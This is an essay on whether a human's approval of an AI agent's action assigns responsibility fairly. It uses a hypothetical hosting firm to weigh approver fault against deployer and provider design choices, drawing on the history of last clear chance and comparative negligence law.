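# Does a human's final sign-off on an AI agent's action put blame where control lies?

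## Approval checkpoints and the question of who answers

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, sending messages, editing files or moving money. Many organisations let their agents handle routine steps alone but require a person's permission before a consequential one. An approval checkpoint is the point at which the agent must stop and wait for that permission, and the approver is the person who grants or refuses it. If an approved action does harm, the approver is the obvious person to hold responsible, but may not have been the person best able to prevent it. Somebody else may have decided, months earlier, what the agent could access and whether anyone could undo its mistakes.

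There is no agreed definition of an agent, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says that agents commonly plan, make decisions and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from systems that answer to systems that act. For example, if a chatbot recommends deleting a database, someone still has to type the command, whereas an agent with access to the database can issue it itself.

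How often an agent has to ask for approval is a choice. IMDA describes arrangements from a human reviewing every action to an agent working without asking, perhaps with an audit afterwards. In between, the agent asks before significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, or only before critical ones, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount.

### One action through a checkpoint

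*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends a design in which deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and a human reviews the rest. How an action is sorted depends on whether anyone can reverse it and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working version, a platform on which coding agents help run scientific workflows. An agent can read logs without asking and may edit files in the user's own workflow and data directories. Writing anywhere else in the home directory always triggers a prompt, because an agent that could quietly rewrite its own configuration might change its own permissions.

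Of the mechanisms that *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys, only approval at runtime pauses the agent so that a human can decide. The approver may see a raw command, a set of changes to a file or a whole plan. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent and one of IMDA's case studies, adds an explanation in plain language. In one example, the user sees a dense one-line command for backing up a database, along with a note that the agent will copy and compress the data and leave the original alone. This helps, but an approver who cannot read the command has to trust an explanation from the same system that proposed the command.

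The simplest approval prompt offers two answers, allow or deny. Some products let the approver attach comments or changes, and some let one answer cover later cases. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for the session, while permission to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can be permanent for that project or command. The software can still require new approval if a later command looks suspicious. An agent may therefore act on permission that a person gave weeks earlier.

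Once the approver answers, software takes over again. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing agents inside companies, approval lets execution continue and refusal ends it. If nobody answers in time, the action terminates or stays on hold, depending on how the organisation configured the system. This separates the agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to permit it. The approver exercises that authority on the organisation's behalf, usually by choosing from options that other people wrote.

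### A hosting firm, its engineer and its clients

In a hypothetical case, a hosting firm, which stores websites and databases for other businesses, runs a maintenance agent. The agent proposes 50,000 actions a year, and one engineer approves or rejects each one in about 10 seconds. Ten of those actions would each destroy client data worth $40,000. The engineer catches three and approves the other seven, which destroy data worth $280,000. For $30,000 a year, less than the loss from any one deletion, the firm could have restricted the agent's power to delete and kept backups, but it did neither.

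At ten seconds each, the engineer's 200 daily approval prompts take a little more than half an hour a day, or about 139 hours over a year of 250 working days. One proposal in 5,000 is dangerous, so a dangerous one appears every five weeks on average. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a hypothetical with a heavier load, in which a reviewer goes through 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent and approves freezing customers' accounts.

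Four parties matter in the hosting case, and most of them have made their important decisions before the prompt appears. The provider builds and supplies the agent or the model behind it, and decides what the agent is capable of, what a prompt displays and what the default settings are. This role is often split among several companies, and IMDA separates model developers from those who supply platforms, applications and tools.

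The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, here the hosting firm. It decides which systems the agent can reach, which actions require a sign-off, how many sign-offs one engineer must handle and whether backups exist. Different parts of the firm make these decisions. In IMDA's illustration, senior leaders set the permitted uses and the limits on data access, product teams design and test the agent, and a security team defines the basic safeguards. Employees who use the agent must attend training, follow the usage policies and report faults.

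The engineer makes the last decision, but can only approve the action or refuse it. The engineer can complain about the workload, but someone else has to act on the complaint. The person harmed is the client, who chose this host and may have kept copies elsewhere, but never sees an approval prompt.

One person can hold several of these roles. A freelance programmer who installs a coding agent on a laptop and loses a week's work to it is the deployer, approver and victim, so the provider is the only other party who could be held responsible. Blame is harder to assign when one person approves the agent's actions and someone else sets the conditions under which they do so.

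### What "responsible" can mean

The question of who was responsible for the lost data can mean several things, one of which is who caused the loss. Lawyers usually begin with the "but for" test, which an act or omission passes if the loss would not have happened without it. The client would still have its data if the engineer had refused the deletion or the firm had kept a restorable copy. The engineer's approval and the firm's failure to keep a copy both pass the test, so causation alone is not enough to decide between them.

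Control is the practical ability to foresee and prevent a harm, which differs from having formal permission to say no. The engineer is allowed to reject any of the 50,000 proposals, but may not be able to tell in ten seconds that a routine-looking clean-up will erase a client's live records.

Blame is a judgement that someone is at fault, and it need not have legal consequences. The engineer's manager may think the seven approvals were careless and say so in an annual review, even if no client sues.

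Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or bear a penalty, and it can arise without fault. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, summarises an English example from a statement on AI harm by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body backed by the Ministry of Justice. A hospital trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even if the trust took every reasonable step to keep patients safe. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the tool's developer.

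Answerability is a duty to explain and justify a decision. The engineer can owe an explanation of why a deletion went ahead and still be blameless. Baum and colleagues distinguish two ways this might happen. A justification shows that the decision was right given the information available. An excuse concedes that something went wrong but gives a reason why blame would be unfair, such as ignorance that the person could not have been expected to remedy. The engineer may be blameworthy only if neither is available.

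Baum and colleagues add that responsibility "is not a pie". One party's duty to answer does not shrink because another party has one too, so a provider and the person who set an agent to work can each owe a full explanation of the same harm. This seems right about explanations, but it does not apply to compensation, which Baum and colleagues treat as a separate question. A client who has lost $40,000 should recover it only once, and someone has to decide who pays. Missing records can also make it hard to give any account at all. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how software developers work with coding agents, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

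### The elements of negligence

The taskforce expects contracts to settle most questions of liability for AI harms in England, and negligence to be the main framework where they do not. Negligence is the part of the law that makes people pay for carelessness. The standard elements a claimant must prove are "duty, breach, cause, and damage", according to UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia site.

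A duty of care is an obligation not to expose another person to an unreasonable risk of harm. A defendant breaches it by failing to act as a reasonable person would. *Negligence Torts*, an American teaching text from VCU Pressbooks, adds that professionals must act as a reasonable professional would. The breach must also have caused the damage. Some scholars count five elements because causation involves both a factual question, whether the breach made a difference, and a legal one, whether the loss is too remote from the breach for the defendant to be liable. In A&O Shearman's summary, the English version of the legal test requires the loss to be sufficiently foreseeable.

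A client of the hosting firm could argue these four elements in more than one way. The client could allege that the breach was the engineer's approval of a destructive command after a glance, or the firm's decision to give an agent unrestricted power to delete without backups. Either breach could be a factual cause of the same damage, so the four elements alone do not make the last person to act the target of the claim. The taskforce does think it likely to be negligent for someone who uses AI professionally to exercise no oversight over its outputs. That gives a firm a legal reason to have a person review the agent's actions, but it does not settle how much that person must be able to catch.

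### Two views of the sign-off

The case against relying on the approver is that a sign-off assigns responsibility to whoever decided last, and that person was not necessarily well placed to prevent the harm. Accident law had a similar rule, last clear chance, which depended on who had the later opportunity to avoid an accident.

The usual idea of a "human in the loop" is just as narrow. In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define the term as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm, which they think is how regulators implicitly define it. The definition doesn't require the individual to be good at the job. The scholars themselves call it misleading, because focusing on one decision hides the people who designed the system, chose its data, bought it and deployed it. A human in the loop can shield these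 people from blame, even though some of them may have been better able to prevent the accident.

Darapaneni and colleagues take a similar position on their loan reviewer. In their example, the agent inferred that a customer was a woman and acted on that inference. They would fix the fault at the stage where the agent formed the grounds for its action, instead of asking a reviewer to catch the results. They read European and Indian data protection law as keeping the organisation accountable no matter who approved the action. They offer this as a proposition, and note that no court has yet divided responsibility between the party an agent acts for and the person who reviews its actions.

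The rival view is that a system becomes accountable by having a named person who can refuse. The Singapore government's announcement of its framework, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, comes close to equating checkpoints with accountability in the phrase "making humans meaningfully accountable for agents by defining significant checkpoints". *AgenticOS* (2026), which proposes an operating system built around agents, takes the same view. It argues that software can decide whether an agent may start a certain kind of operation, but that final responsibility for signing a contract or transferring funds cannot pass to an automated executor, so an identifiable person must authorise high-risk decisions. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) also seem to want such a person. One insisted that if an agent is going to change the settings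 on machinery, "there has to be a human validation", and others feared that agents would keep running with no clear owner to switch them off.

A serious argument for naming an approver is that it gives the victim of a harm someone to ask. When a dozen people have contributed to the harm, each can point to the others, and the victim may get no answer from anyone. An approver who expects to be questioned also has a reason to check the next approval prompt more carefully.

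Under the Singapore framework, organisations are still accountable as deployers. IMDA advises them to watch for approvers who rarely refuse or who answer very quickly, since either may indicate rubber-stamping. The hosting engineer would show both signs, but even a perfect approver would refuse only ten of the 50,000 proposals, or 0.02%. A refusal rate that low could not easily distinguish a fully attentive approver from one who was paying no attention.

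The two views agree about some approvers. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human with the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision might legitimately bear responsibility for it, such as a physician who considers a software recommendation but keeps the authority to decide. The views disagree about approvers who lack one of these, and how much they disagree depends on what the rival view would require of them. If a named person must only explain each approval, the hosting engineer could do that while the firm still owed its own explanation. Making the approver take the blame or pay for the damage would be a much greater demand. If the firm can blame the engineer for approving a deletion and still leave deletion unrestricted, it will have little reason to spend the $30,000, and next year's dangerous proposals will still go to the engineer for approval.

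## The last clear chance rule and the search for the last wrongdoer

English and American courts spent more than a century deciding when a later mistake excuses an earlier one. The line of cases usually begins with the King's Bench's *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809). A householder in Derby who was making repairs had put a pole across part of the road, leaving another way past it. A rider left a nearby public house at eight on an August evening, rode as fast as his horse could go, hit the pole and sued. There was still enough light to see the pole from a hundred yards away. The trial judge told the jury to find for the householder if a rider using ordinary care would have avoided the pole, and the jury found for the householder. Lord Ellenborough, the Chief Justice, refused a new trial. He said the claim required both an obstruction that was the householder's fault and "no want of ordinary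 care to avoid it" on the rider's part.

Later courts took this to mean that a careless plaintiff recovers nothing, a rule known as contributory negligence. Van Dongen and Verdam (2016) explain in *The Development of the Concept of Contributory Negligence in English Common Law* that even slight carelessness by the victim defeated the claim, however much worse the defendant had behaved. In an 1838 case, a horse and cart on the wrong side of the road knocked down a woman who was crossing. The judge told the jury that she could win only if the driver's fault alone had caused the accident. Some juries seem to have softened the rule by overlooking small faults, but the law itself allowed only full damages or none.

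The best-known exception is *Davies v. Mann*, an 1842 Court of Exchequer case whose report Whitney reproduces. The owner of a donkey had fettered its front feet and left it to graze on a public road about eight yards wide. The defendant's waggon, moving at what a witness called a "smartish pace" with the driver some way behind the horses, ran the donkey over. The trial judge said that leaving the donkey there might have been illegal, but told the jury to find for its owner if the driver could have avoided the accident with ordinary care. The jury awarded the owner 40 shillings. The defendant's lawyer cited *Butterfield* and argued that neither party can sue when both are at fault. The judges disagreed, and one of them, Baron Parke, thought that this argument would also excuse someone who drove over a man asleep in the road.

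The exception, which became known as last clear chance, let a careless victim recover in full from a defendant who had the later opportunity to avoid the accident and carelessly missed it. Rozas (1967), in *The Last Clear Chance Doctrine in Louisiana*, explains each part of the name. The defendant must have had the means to avoid the accident after the victim's danger became apparent (a chance), a reasonable person would have used them (a clear chance), and nobody had a later opportunity (the last chance). American lawyers also called it the "jackass doctrine". Charles Beach, who published a treatise on contributory negligence in 1885, wanted courts to repudiate the donkey case and complained about its "pernicious and mischief-making authority" (quoted in Abraham and White, 2025, *Tort Law's Temporality Impasse*).

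### An older rule about who acted last

In both *Butterfield* and *Davies*, the party whose carelessness came later lost, although the careless victim lost in the first case and won in the second. The pole was in the road before the rider arrived, and the donkey was there before the waggon. The Yale law professor Fleming James, in *Last Clear Chance* (1938), argues that a much older idea can account for both results. Medieval courts refused to compensate a plaintiff whose own act had led directly to his injury, whether or not the act was blameworthy. On this view, *Davies* was not an innovation and looked like one only to later writers who assumed that any fault by the victim had always been a complete defence.

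In the early nineteenth century, judges applied a similar idea to defendants. Under the last-wrongdoer rule, an injured person could recover only from the last responsible actor whose wrong had contributed to the injury. Abraham and White trace the rule to *Vicars v. Wilcocks* (1806), in which a man falsely accused a worker of cutting a landowner's wood for his own use, and the landowner wrongly dismissed the worker, who sued his accuser and lost. Lawyers understood the case to mean that only the landowner was liable, because he had acted last. The rule's appeal seems to have been certainty, since only one person would be liable for each injury.

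Courts gave up this protection for defendants during the nineteenth century. In an 1872 English case, a gas company's negligence had let a shop fill with gas, and someone carried in a lighted candle. The company was still liable to a person injured in the explosion. American courts came to hold the first wrongdoer liable in most cases where the second person's carelessness was foreseeable. James says that by 1938 the last-wrongdoer rule was almost obsolete as a defence but still helped careless victims through last clear chance.

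This gave two meanings to "proximate cause", the legal term for a cause close enough to the harm to carry liability. If the collision with the donkey had hurt a passer-by, the passer-by could have sued both the donkey's owner and the waggon's, at least under the law of James's day. But when the donkey's owner sued, courts called his carelessness a mere "condition" or "remote cause" and the driver's the only proximate one. Francis Bohlen, an American tort scholar, had seen this problem by 1908. Abraham and White quote his conclusion that the rule enforced an "arbitrary legal conception of proximity".

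English judges could have let juries reduce damages when both sides were at fault. In *Raisin v. Mitchell* (1839), which James discusses, the court told the jury that the plaintiff could not recover if his own want of care was to blame in any degree. The jury gave him half his damages anyway and explained that there were faults on both sides. The defendant argued that this explanation meant he had won, but Chief Justice Tindal answered that there may be faults "to a certain extent" and let the verdict stand. Later courts followed *Davies* instead.

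The choice made a large difference to victims. Suppose a client of the hosting firm carelessly kept no copy of its data and lost $40,000 when the engineer approved a deletion. The client would recover nothing under the total bar and the full $40,000 under last clear chance. The jury in *Raisin* might have given it $20,000.

### Four kinds of accident

Most of the cases that followed involved trains, streetcars and cars. The victim might be helpless (unable to escape by the time the defendant could act) or merely inattentive (able to step out of danger but unaware of it). The defendant might have seen the danger or missed it by not looking. James found that American courts generally reached the following results.

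| Victim | Defendant | Usual result | Who had the later chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpless | Saw the danger | Victim recovered everywhere | Defendant |
| Helpless | Should have seen it | Victim recovered in most states | Defendant |
| Inattentive | Saw the danger | Victim usually recovered | Often the victim |
| Inattentive | Should have seen it | Victim usually lost | Often the victim |

Timing explains the results for helpless victims well enough. Once the donkey was in the road with its feet tied, only the driver could prevent the collision. A minority of courts, including New York's, refused recovery unless the defendant had actually discovered the danger. Some of them thought a chance the defendant hadn't noticed could hardly be a "clear" one.

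The results for inattentive victims are much harder to explain by timing. In James's example, a deaf man walks towards a streetcar track without looking. The driver sees him for a long time and sounds the gong. A reasonable driver would realise that the man can't hear it, but this one does not, and the streetcar hits the man the moment he steps into its path. The streetcar needs 40 feet to stop, but the man can stop immediately, so he has the later chance to avoid the accident. A strict last-wrongdoer rule would therefore deny him damages. Most courts let such victims recover damages, and said that they were applying last clear chance.

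Now suppose that the motorman was careless and never saw the man. The distances and times are the same, but in James's survey all but one or two courts would have denied recovery because last clear chance did not apply. Since the order of events has not changed, the difference must lie in what the motorman knew.

The rule seemed fair because, as Bohlen put it, the victim's fault in the typical case is a want of "pre-caution" and the defendant's is a want of "caution in the crisis". The donkey's owner failed to guard against a danger that had not yet arisen, while the driver failed to deal with one directly in front of his horses. James thinks people generally find the second kind of failure more blameworthy. The contrast is less helpful when both parties are inattentive in the crisis, as when a pedestrian lost in thought meets a motorman counting his fares, or when the defendant does everything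 possible in the crisis but has already made the accident unavoidable.

### A railway without a working brake

The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for Canada, faced that last problem in 1915. CaseMine's *Ultimate Negligence Overriding Contributory Negligence* gives the facts. An electric railway car in British Columbia struck and killed Benjamin Sands at a level crossing. The jury found that Sands had not watched properly for traffic. But the car was going too fast and had a defective brake, so it could not stop in time. If the court had counted only the opportunities to avoid the collision that actually existed at the crossing, Sands would have had the last one and his estate would have lost.

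The estate won in the Privy Council's *British Columbia Electric Railway Company, Limited v. Loach* (1915, usually dated to the 1916 law report). James explains the reasoning with a passage from John Salmond's treatise on torts. A last opportunity to avoid the accident that a defendant would have had but for his own earlier negligence is "equivalent in law to one which he actually had". In Salmond's example, a drunk man driving a cart hits another vehicle, and he cannot excuse himself by pointing out that he was asleep at the bottom of the cart when he needed to steer. The Privy Council observed that without such a rule, a railway would be better off in court with a bad brake and a good driver than with a good brake and a careless driver.

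Most American courts would not go this far. If liability depends on who did wrong last, conduct at each moment is judged by what a reasonable person could have done with the equipment at hand. A driver who does his best with a bad brake commits no new wrong at the crossing. The company's failure to repair the brake may, as James says, be the more serious fault, but it was not the last one. He also notes that *Loach* treats the two sides unequally, because it deems a railway that has disabled itself to have kept its last chance but treats a victim who has drunk himself unconscious as helpless.

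James objects that under the American position, more negligence can produce less liability. Suppose the motorman is counting fares and doesn't see a pedestrian who is already in the car's path. The company pays if he could have stopped in time by looking up, but it pays nothing if the brakes were so bad that looking up would have made no difference.

The torts scholar Fowler Harper offered a compromise. He thought a company should be liable if poor headlights kept its driver from seeing the danger, because the duty to look for danger includes having the equipment to find it. But if the driver saw the danger and the brakes then failed, the earlier negligence would not count. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of American law, apparently took the same view. James saw no basis for the distinction, since a reasonable driver has to avoid danger as well as see it.

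### Comparing faults without admitting it

James thinks that courts applying last clear chance were to a large extent comparing one party's fault with the other's, though nearly all of them denied it. He hypothesizes that most people want a careless victim to get some compensation, though less than a blameless one, and think that a driver who endangers others should fare worse than a pedestrian who endangers only himself. Contributory negligence did not let judges divide the loss, so they used timing to choose the party who seemed more at fault.

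He admits that he cannot prove much of this. Some of his evidence is the opinion of jurors and trial lawyers that juries already split damages according to fault, whatever the judge told them. The pattern of decisions is better evidence. Courts distinguished a motorman who saw the deaf man from one who did not. A rule about sequence hardly explains that distinction, but it makes sense if seeing the danger makes the failure worse. Knowledge alone would not explain *Loach*, where the railway lost because of its brake and its speed, whatever its driver had noticed.

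Used in this way, timing was often a reasonable guide. Rozas argues that a court forced to choose between two careless parties can hardly be criticised for relying on sequence when it "generally leads to the proper solution". In *Davies*, the donkey's owner had committed a fairly small fault, while the driver alone could prevent the collision and had room to go round. Rozas adds that trains and streetcars could seriously injure other people, which was a reason to expect more care from their drivers. The rule also makes sense because the later party often knows more. The owner could only guess that a waggon might come along too fast, but a driver in his proper place would have seen the donkey.

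Rozas also gives a good counter-example. On a foggy night, a train blocks an especially dangerous road crossing where the railway has provided no working signals, flagmen or flares. A motorist driving too fast to stop within the range of his headlights hits the train. His carelessness came after the railway's, but it would be strange to call it the greater fault. In James's words, the worst wrongdoer "is by no means always a last wrongdoer".

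The rule worked worse when the timing was close. In Connecticut, a pedestrian's claim could depend on whether the motorman could still have prevented the accident after the pedestrian crossed an imaginary line marking the edge of the approaching car. A last opportunity an instant before that was not enough. A few courts went further and denied recovery to anyone who was breaking a law at the time. One such person was a photographer taking pictures from the middle of a street, contrary to a city ordinance. Because he was doing wrong at every moment, the person who injured him could never be the last wrongdoer. These distinctions decided whether a victim received full damages or none. Most American courts that have considered the matter since adopting comparative fault have abandoned the last clear chance rule.

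### The approver's place in these cases

In *Davies* and the streetcar cases, the person with the last chance was an employee, either the defendant's waggon driver or the streetcar company's motorman, and the claim was against the employer. The courts had to choose between the victim and the business, not between the motorman and whoever had neglected the brakes. The old cases therefore give no direct support for moving blame from a firm to the employee who approves an AI agent's actions.

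They also concern victims who were themselves careless. A client that took reasonable care of its data is more like the person hurt in the gas explosion. It could sue the hosting firm for giving an agent unrestricted power to delete. The firm could not escape liability merely because an engineer later approved the command carelessly, since a careless approval is quite foreseeable when one person has to handle 200 a day.

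The cases are still useful as an analogy, though. Suppose the client carelessly kept no copy, and the agent will carry out its command as soon as the engineer approves it. The client is then as helpless as the donkey. The case for blaming the person with the last chance is plainest if the engineer reads the command, understands that it will erase live records and approves it anyway. If the engineer only glances at the command, but a proper reading would have revealed the danger, most courts would still have found a missed last chance.

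An inattentive client could still prevent the loss by paying attention. Suppose the firm emails a week ahead to say that it will delete certain databases unless the client objects, and the client never opens the email. A motorman was entitled to assume that a pedestrian would step back from the track until something suggested otherwise, and the engineer might likewise assume that the client had no objection. But an engineer who can see that the database is in use, and knows that the client has not read the email, can no longer assume this and is in the position of the motorman who saw the deaf man. If the engineer also failed to look, the client would probably have recovered nothing.

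None of these four situations fits an approver who looks carefully and still cannot see the danger. James considers someone who looks but sees nothing because the lighting is poor. That person does no wrong at that moment, although failing to provide better light may have been negligent earlier. An approval prompt can obscure a danger in the same way. If it describes the deletion as a routine clean-up, and nothing on the screen shows that the files belong to a live client, the engineer has no real chance to prevent the loss.

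*Loach* is the closest match, because the firm chose how much information the engineer would get and how many proposals there would be, and those choices disabled the engineer much as the bad brake disabled the driver. On the Privy Council's reasoning, the firm could not defend itself by saying that its engineer was unable to see the danger. On the usual American reasoning, that defence might have worked, at least against a careless client. It would have been stronger the less the prompt showed, which gives firms a reason to design bad prompts. Harper's compromise would have helped the client, because an uninformative prompt is more like a poor headlight than a bad brake.

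The ten seconds that the engineer spends on each proposal are harder to classify. Spending two minutes on each of the 200 daily proposals would take six hours and 40 minutes. If the firm had set aside that much time, and two minutes was enough to spot a dangerous deletion, then a ten-second glance was the engineer's own lack of caution in the crisis. If the engineer had to fit the approvals around a full day of other work, the shortage of time is comparable to the brake. The old courts held everyone to the standard of a reasonable person, so they would not have excused habitual inattention. But they did ask what a reasonable person could have done in the same situation, so a workload that nobody could handle properly would matter.

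*Loach* is also less helpful when the provider designs the prompt and the deployer employs the approver. The railway was responsible for both the faulty brake and the driver who was supposed to use it, so the decision gives no guidance on how two companies should share the loss.

The engineer may not have had the last chance to prevent the loss. A railway cannot fit a new brake while the car is approaching the crossing, but the hosting firm could have copied the client's data on the morning of the deletion. It could also have kept deleted files for a month before erasing them permanently, which would have put the last chance to save the data weeks after the engineer's approval.

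## Comparative fault and what replaced the last chance

Last clear chance softened contributory negligence but was itself an all-or-nothing rule. Sobelsohn (1985), in *Comparing Fault*, points out that such exceptions made the law less harsh overall without making individual cases fairer. Comparative fault, the modern rule, divides responsibility among the parties according to their fault. Parliament adopted it for Britain in 1945, and more than 30 American states had some form of it by 1978.

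### The 1945 Act

English judges had long divided losses, but only at sea. When two ships collided and both were at fault, the court split the damage, at first equally and after 1911 in proportion to fault. In 1939 a committee of lawyers proposed doing the same on land. Steele explains in *Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945*, a history of the resulting statute, that the first draft copied the maritime rule too closely and would have added up everybody's damage and divided the total. The family of a miner who died partly through his own carelessness might then have owed money for the mine's broken machinery.

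The final version deals only with the claimant's loss. Under section 1 of the *Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945*, a claimant's own fault no longer defeats the claim. The court works out the full damages and reduces them by the amount it thinks "just and equitable", given the claimant's share of the responsibility.

That section does not abolish the last opportunity rule. The committee had denied that there was such a rule, and wanted no change in how courts decided whose act had caused the harm. After the Act, Lord Simon, the Lord Chancellor who had secured it, still explained the donkey case by calling the driver's negligence the sole cause. But in a 1949 case about a man killed while riding on the outside steps of a dustcart, Lord Justice Denning saw that the Act's practical effect would be wider. He said judges had picked out one cause from several so that careless victims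 would not be barred from all damages, and could now "have regard to all the causes and apportion the damages accordingly". Steele thinks the Act and later changes in the law of causation together ended the rule.

### Florida and California

American judges were more explicit. In *Hoffman v. Jones* (1973), the Supreme Court of Florida replaced contributory negligence with comparative negligence and said that last clear chance would "of course, no longer have any application". Florida's courts had already reached that conclusion in *Loftin v. Nolin* (1956) for the cases in which the state then compared fault. The legislature had passed a comparative negligence bill in 1943, but the governor vetoed it. The appeals court in *Hoffman* had abandoned contributory negligence on its own initiative, and the justices held that it had no authority to overrule them, even though they agreed with the change.

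The fullest argument for the change is in the Supreme Court of California's *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975). In November 1968, Nga Li was driving in Los Angeles when she stopped about 70 feet before a junction at the top of a hill, then turned left across three oncoming lanes towards a service station. A Yellow Cab driver came over the crest at about 30 miles an hour, drove through a yellow light and hit the right rear of her car. The trial judge found the taxi's speed unsafe, but also found that Li had turned when an oncoming vehicle was close enough to be an immediate hazard, so she recovered nothing.

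The majority reversed that judgment mainly because they thought that if liability depends on fault, the extent of the fault should determine the extent of the liability. Juries were also already splitting damages in secret, as James had suspected, but they did it haphazardly, so similar victims got different results. The majority thought this damaged public confidence in the courts. They also rejected the idea that the total bar prevented accidents, quoting the torts scholar William Prosser, who thought it unreal to imagine a speeding motorist worrying about a future lawsuit. Prosser added that one could just as well say the bar caused accidents, by encouraging negligent defendants.

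California's Civil Code was an obstacle because the legislature had put contributory negligence into it in 1872. The code's drafters had cited *Davies v. Mann*, the donkey case, in their notes. The majority concluded that the legislature had wanted last clear chance to soften the old rule and had not meant to stop judges from developing the law further. Two of the seven justices dissented, and one, Justice Clark, argued that the legislature was better placed to choose among the competing systems.

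The Supreme Court of California abolished last clear chance at the same time. It regarded the doctrine as a remedy for the hardship of all-or-nothing recovery, and without that hardship, keeping the remedy would only produce "a windfall to the plaintiff". Suppose a client of the hosting firm is 30% at fault for keeping no copy of data worth $40,000. Dividing the loss by fault gives the client $28,000. If the client could also invoke last clear chance against the firm, it would recover the full $40,000, including the $12,000 attributable to its own carelessness. In *Gustafson v. Benda* (1983), Missouri's judges likewise noted the view that last clear chance was one step towards comparative negligence.

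Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* lists Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C., as the American jurisdictions that still bar a negligent plaintiff from recovering anything. Last clear chance remains an exception there, and a rules committee of the Maryland Courts gives it as one reason why contributory negligence is not always all-or-nothing in that state. A careless hosting client in Virginia might therefore still have to argue about who had the last opportunity to save its data. Several states that divided damages had also kept last clear chance when the California Supreme Court decided *Li*.

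### Pure and modified forms

Florida and California chose pure comparative fault, under which victims recover something however large their share of the fault. The Supreme Court of Florida gave the example of a driver who is 80% responsible for an accident and suffers $20,000 in damage, while the other driver is 20% responsible and unhurt. The second driver owes the first $4,000, because liability should depend on the damage a person causes, whether or not that person was also hurt.

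Modified comparative fault works the same way up to a threshold and then bars the claim. Some states bar victims who are 50% at fault, while others bar only those who are more than 50% at fault. Supporters think a person who is more to blame shouldn't collect from someone who is less to blame. Florida's legislature adopted modified comparative fault in 2023, so the driver in the court's example would now usually get nothing.

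The Supreme Court of California objected that a fault threshold only moves the lottery elsewhere. A plaintiff 49% at fault would recover 51% of the damages, while one 50% at fault would recover nothing. Wisconsin had used such a system for years and had seen many appeals over whether the plaintiff was exactly as negligent as the defendant. The problem gets worse with more parties if the law compares the victim with each defendant separately. If the client, the engineer, the hosting firm and the provider were each 25% at fault, the client could recover nothing under a rule that bars a victim whose fault equals a defendant's.

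### Defective products

All these cases compared one person's carelessness with another's. The Supreme Court of California went further in *Daly v. General Motors Corp* (1978). In October 1970, Kirk Daly hit a metal divider on a Los Angeles freeway at between 50 and 70 miles an hour. His Opel spun round, the driver's door opened, and he was thrown out and killed. Both sides agreed that his injuries would probably have been minor if he had stayed in the car. His family blamed the door latch, which had an exposed push button. General Motors and the other defendants replied that he was drunk, had not locked the door and was not wearing his seat belt.

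The family sued under strict products liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took care. At the time, a user's ordinary carelessness did not reduce such a claim, but unreasonably running a known risk defeated it. Opponents of changing these rules said that a defect could not be compared with a person's negligence. The majority accepted that "equitable apportionment or allocation of loss" might be a more accurate name than comparative fault in a case like this, but thought that jurors could make the comparison. For decades, juries had reduced the damages of careless seamen who sued over unseaworthy ships, and those claims also required no proof of the shipowner's fault.

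The majority also doubted that manufacturers would take less care, since they could not count on the victim of a defect being careless. They thought the existing law created a worse incentive, because a manufacturer could benefit from making a product so obviously defective that the user must have noticed. A railway could once benefit from a bad brake in much the same way.

The Supreme Court of California sent the case back because the jury might have treated Daly's drinking and his unused seat belt as a complete defence, though the law at the time of the trial did not make them one. If a court treated an AI agent as a product, the decision's method could let a jury weigh a defective approval prompt against a careless approval, without proof that the provider was careless too.

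### How a jury sets the shares

Neither *Li* nor *Hoffman* gave juries a formula for dividing responsibility. The American Law Institute's *Torts Apportionment Liability* (2000), part of its Restatement (Third) of Torts, tells them to consider the nature of each person's risky conduct and how strongly that conduct is causally connected to the harm. The nature of the conduct includes whether the person knew about the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. Canadian courts put less weight on causation. According to UBC Wiki's *Apportionment of liability*, they ask how far each party fell below the standard of care, not whose act was the more powerful cause.

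The order of events often affects the Restatement's factors, though it is not one of them. The later party may know more, like the motorman who saw the deaf man. An engineer who knowingly approves the erasure of live records deserves a large share of the fault for that reason. In *Li*, the Supreme Court of California made last clear chance part of "the general process of assessing liability in proportion to fault", so timing became evidence of how much each party was to blame and no longer decided the case.

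Comparative fault resolves some of the puzzles in the old cases. Judges no longer need to pretend that a railway with a bad brake still had a last chance at the crossing, or to distinguish bad headlights from bad brakes. The jury can assign the railway a large share of the fault for failing to fix the brake, whenever that failure happened, and can also assign a share to the inattentive victim. In the hosting case, the firm's decision months earlier to let the agent delete without backups counts in the same way. If the firm's own records showed that the engineer was approving commands in ten seconds, that decision might also count as indifference to a known risk.

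### Dividing one $40,000 loss

Suppose a client who took reasonable care loses data worth $40,000. A jury might put 20% of the fault ($8,000) on the engineer for a careless glance, 50% ($20,000) on the hosting firm for allowing unrestricted deletion without backups, and 30% ($12,000) on the provider for a prompt that described the deletion as a routine clean-up. Another jury could reasonably choose different shares.

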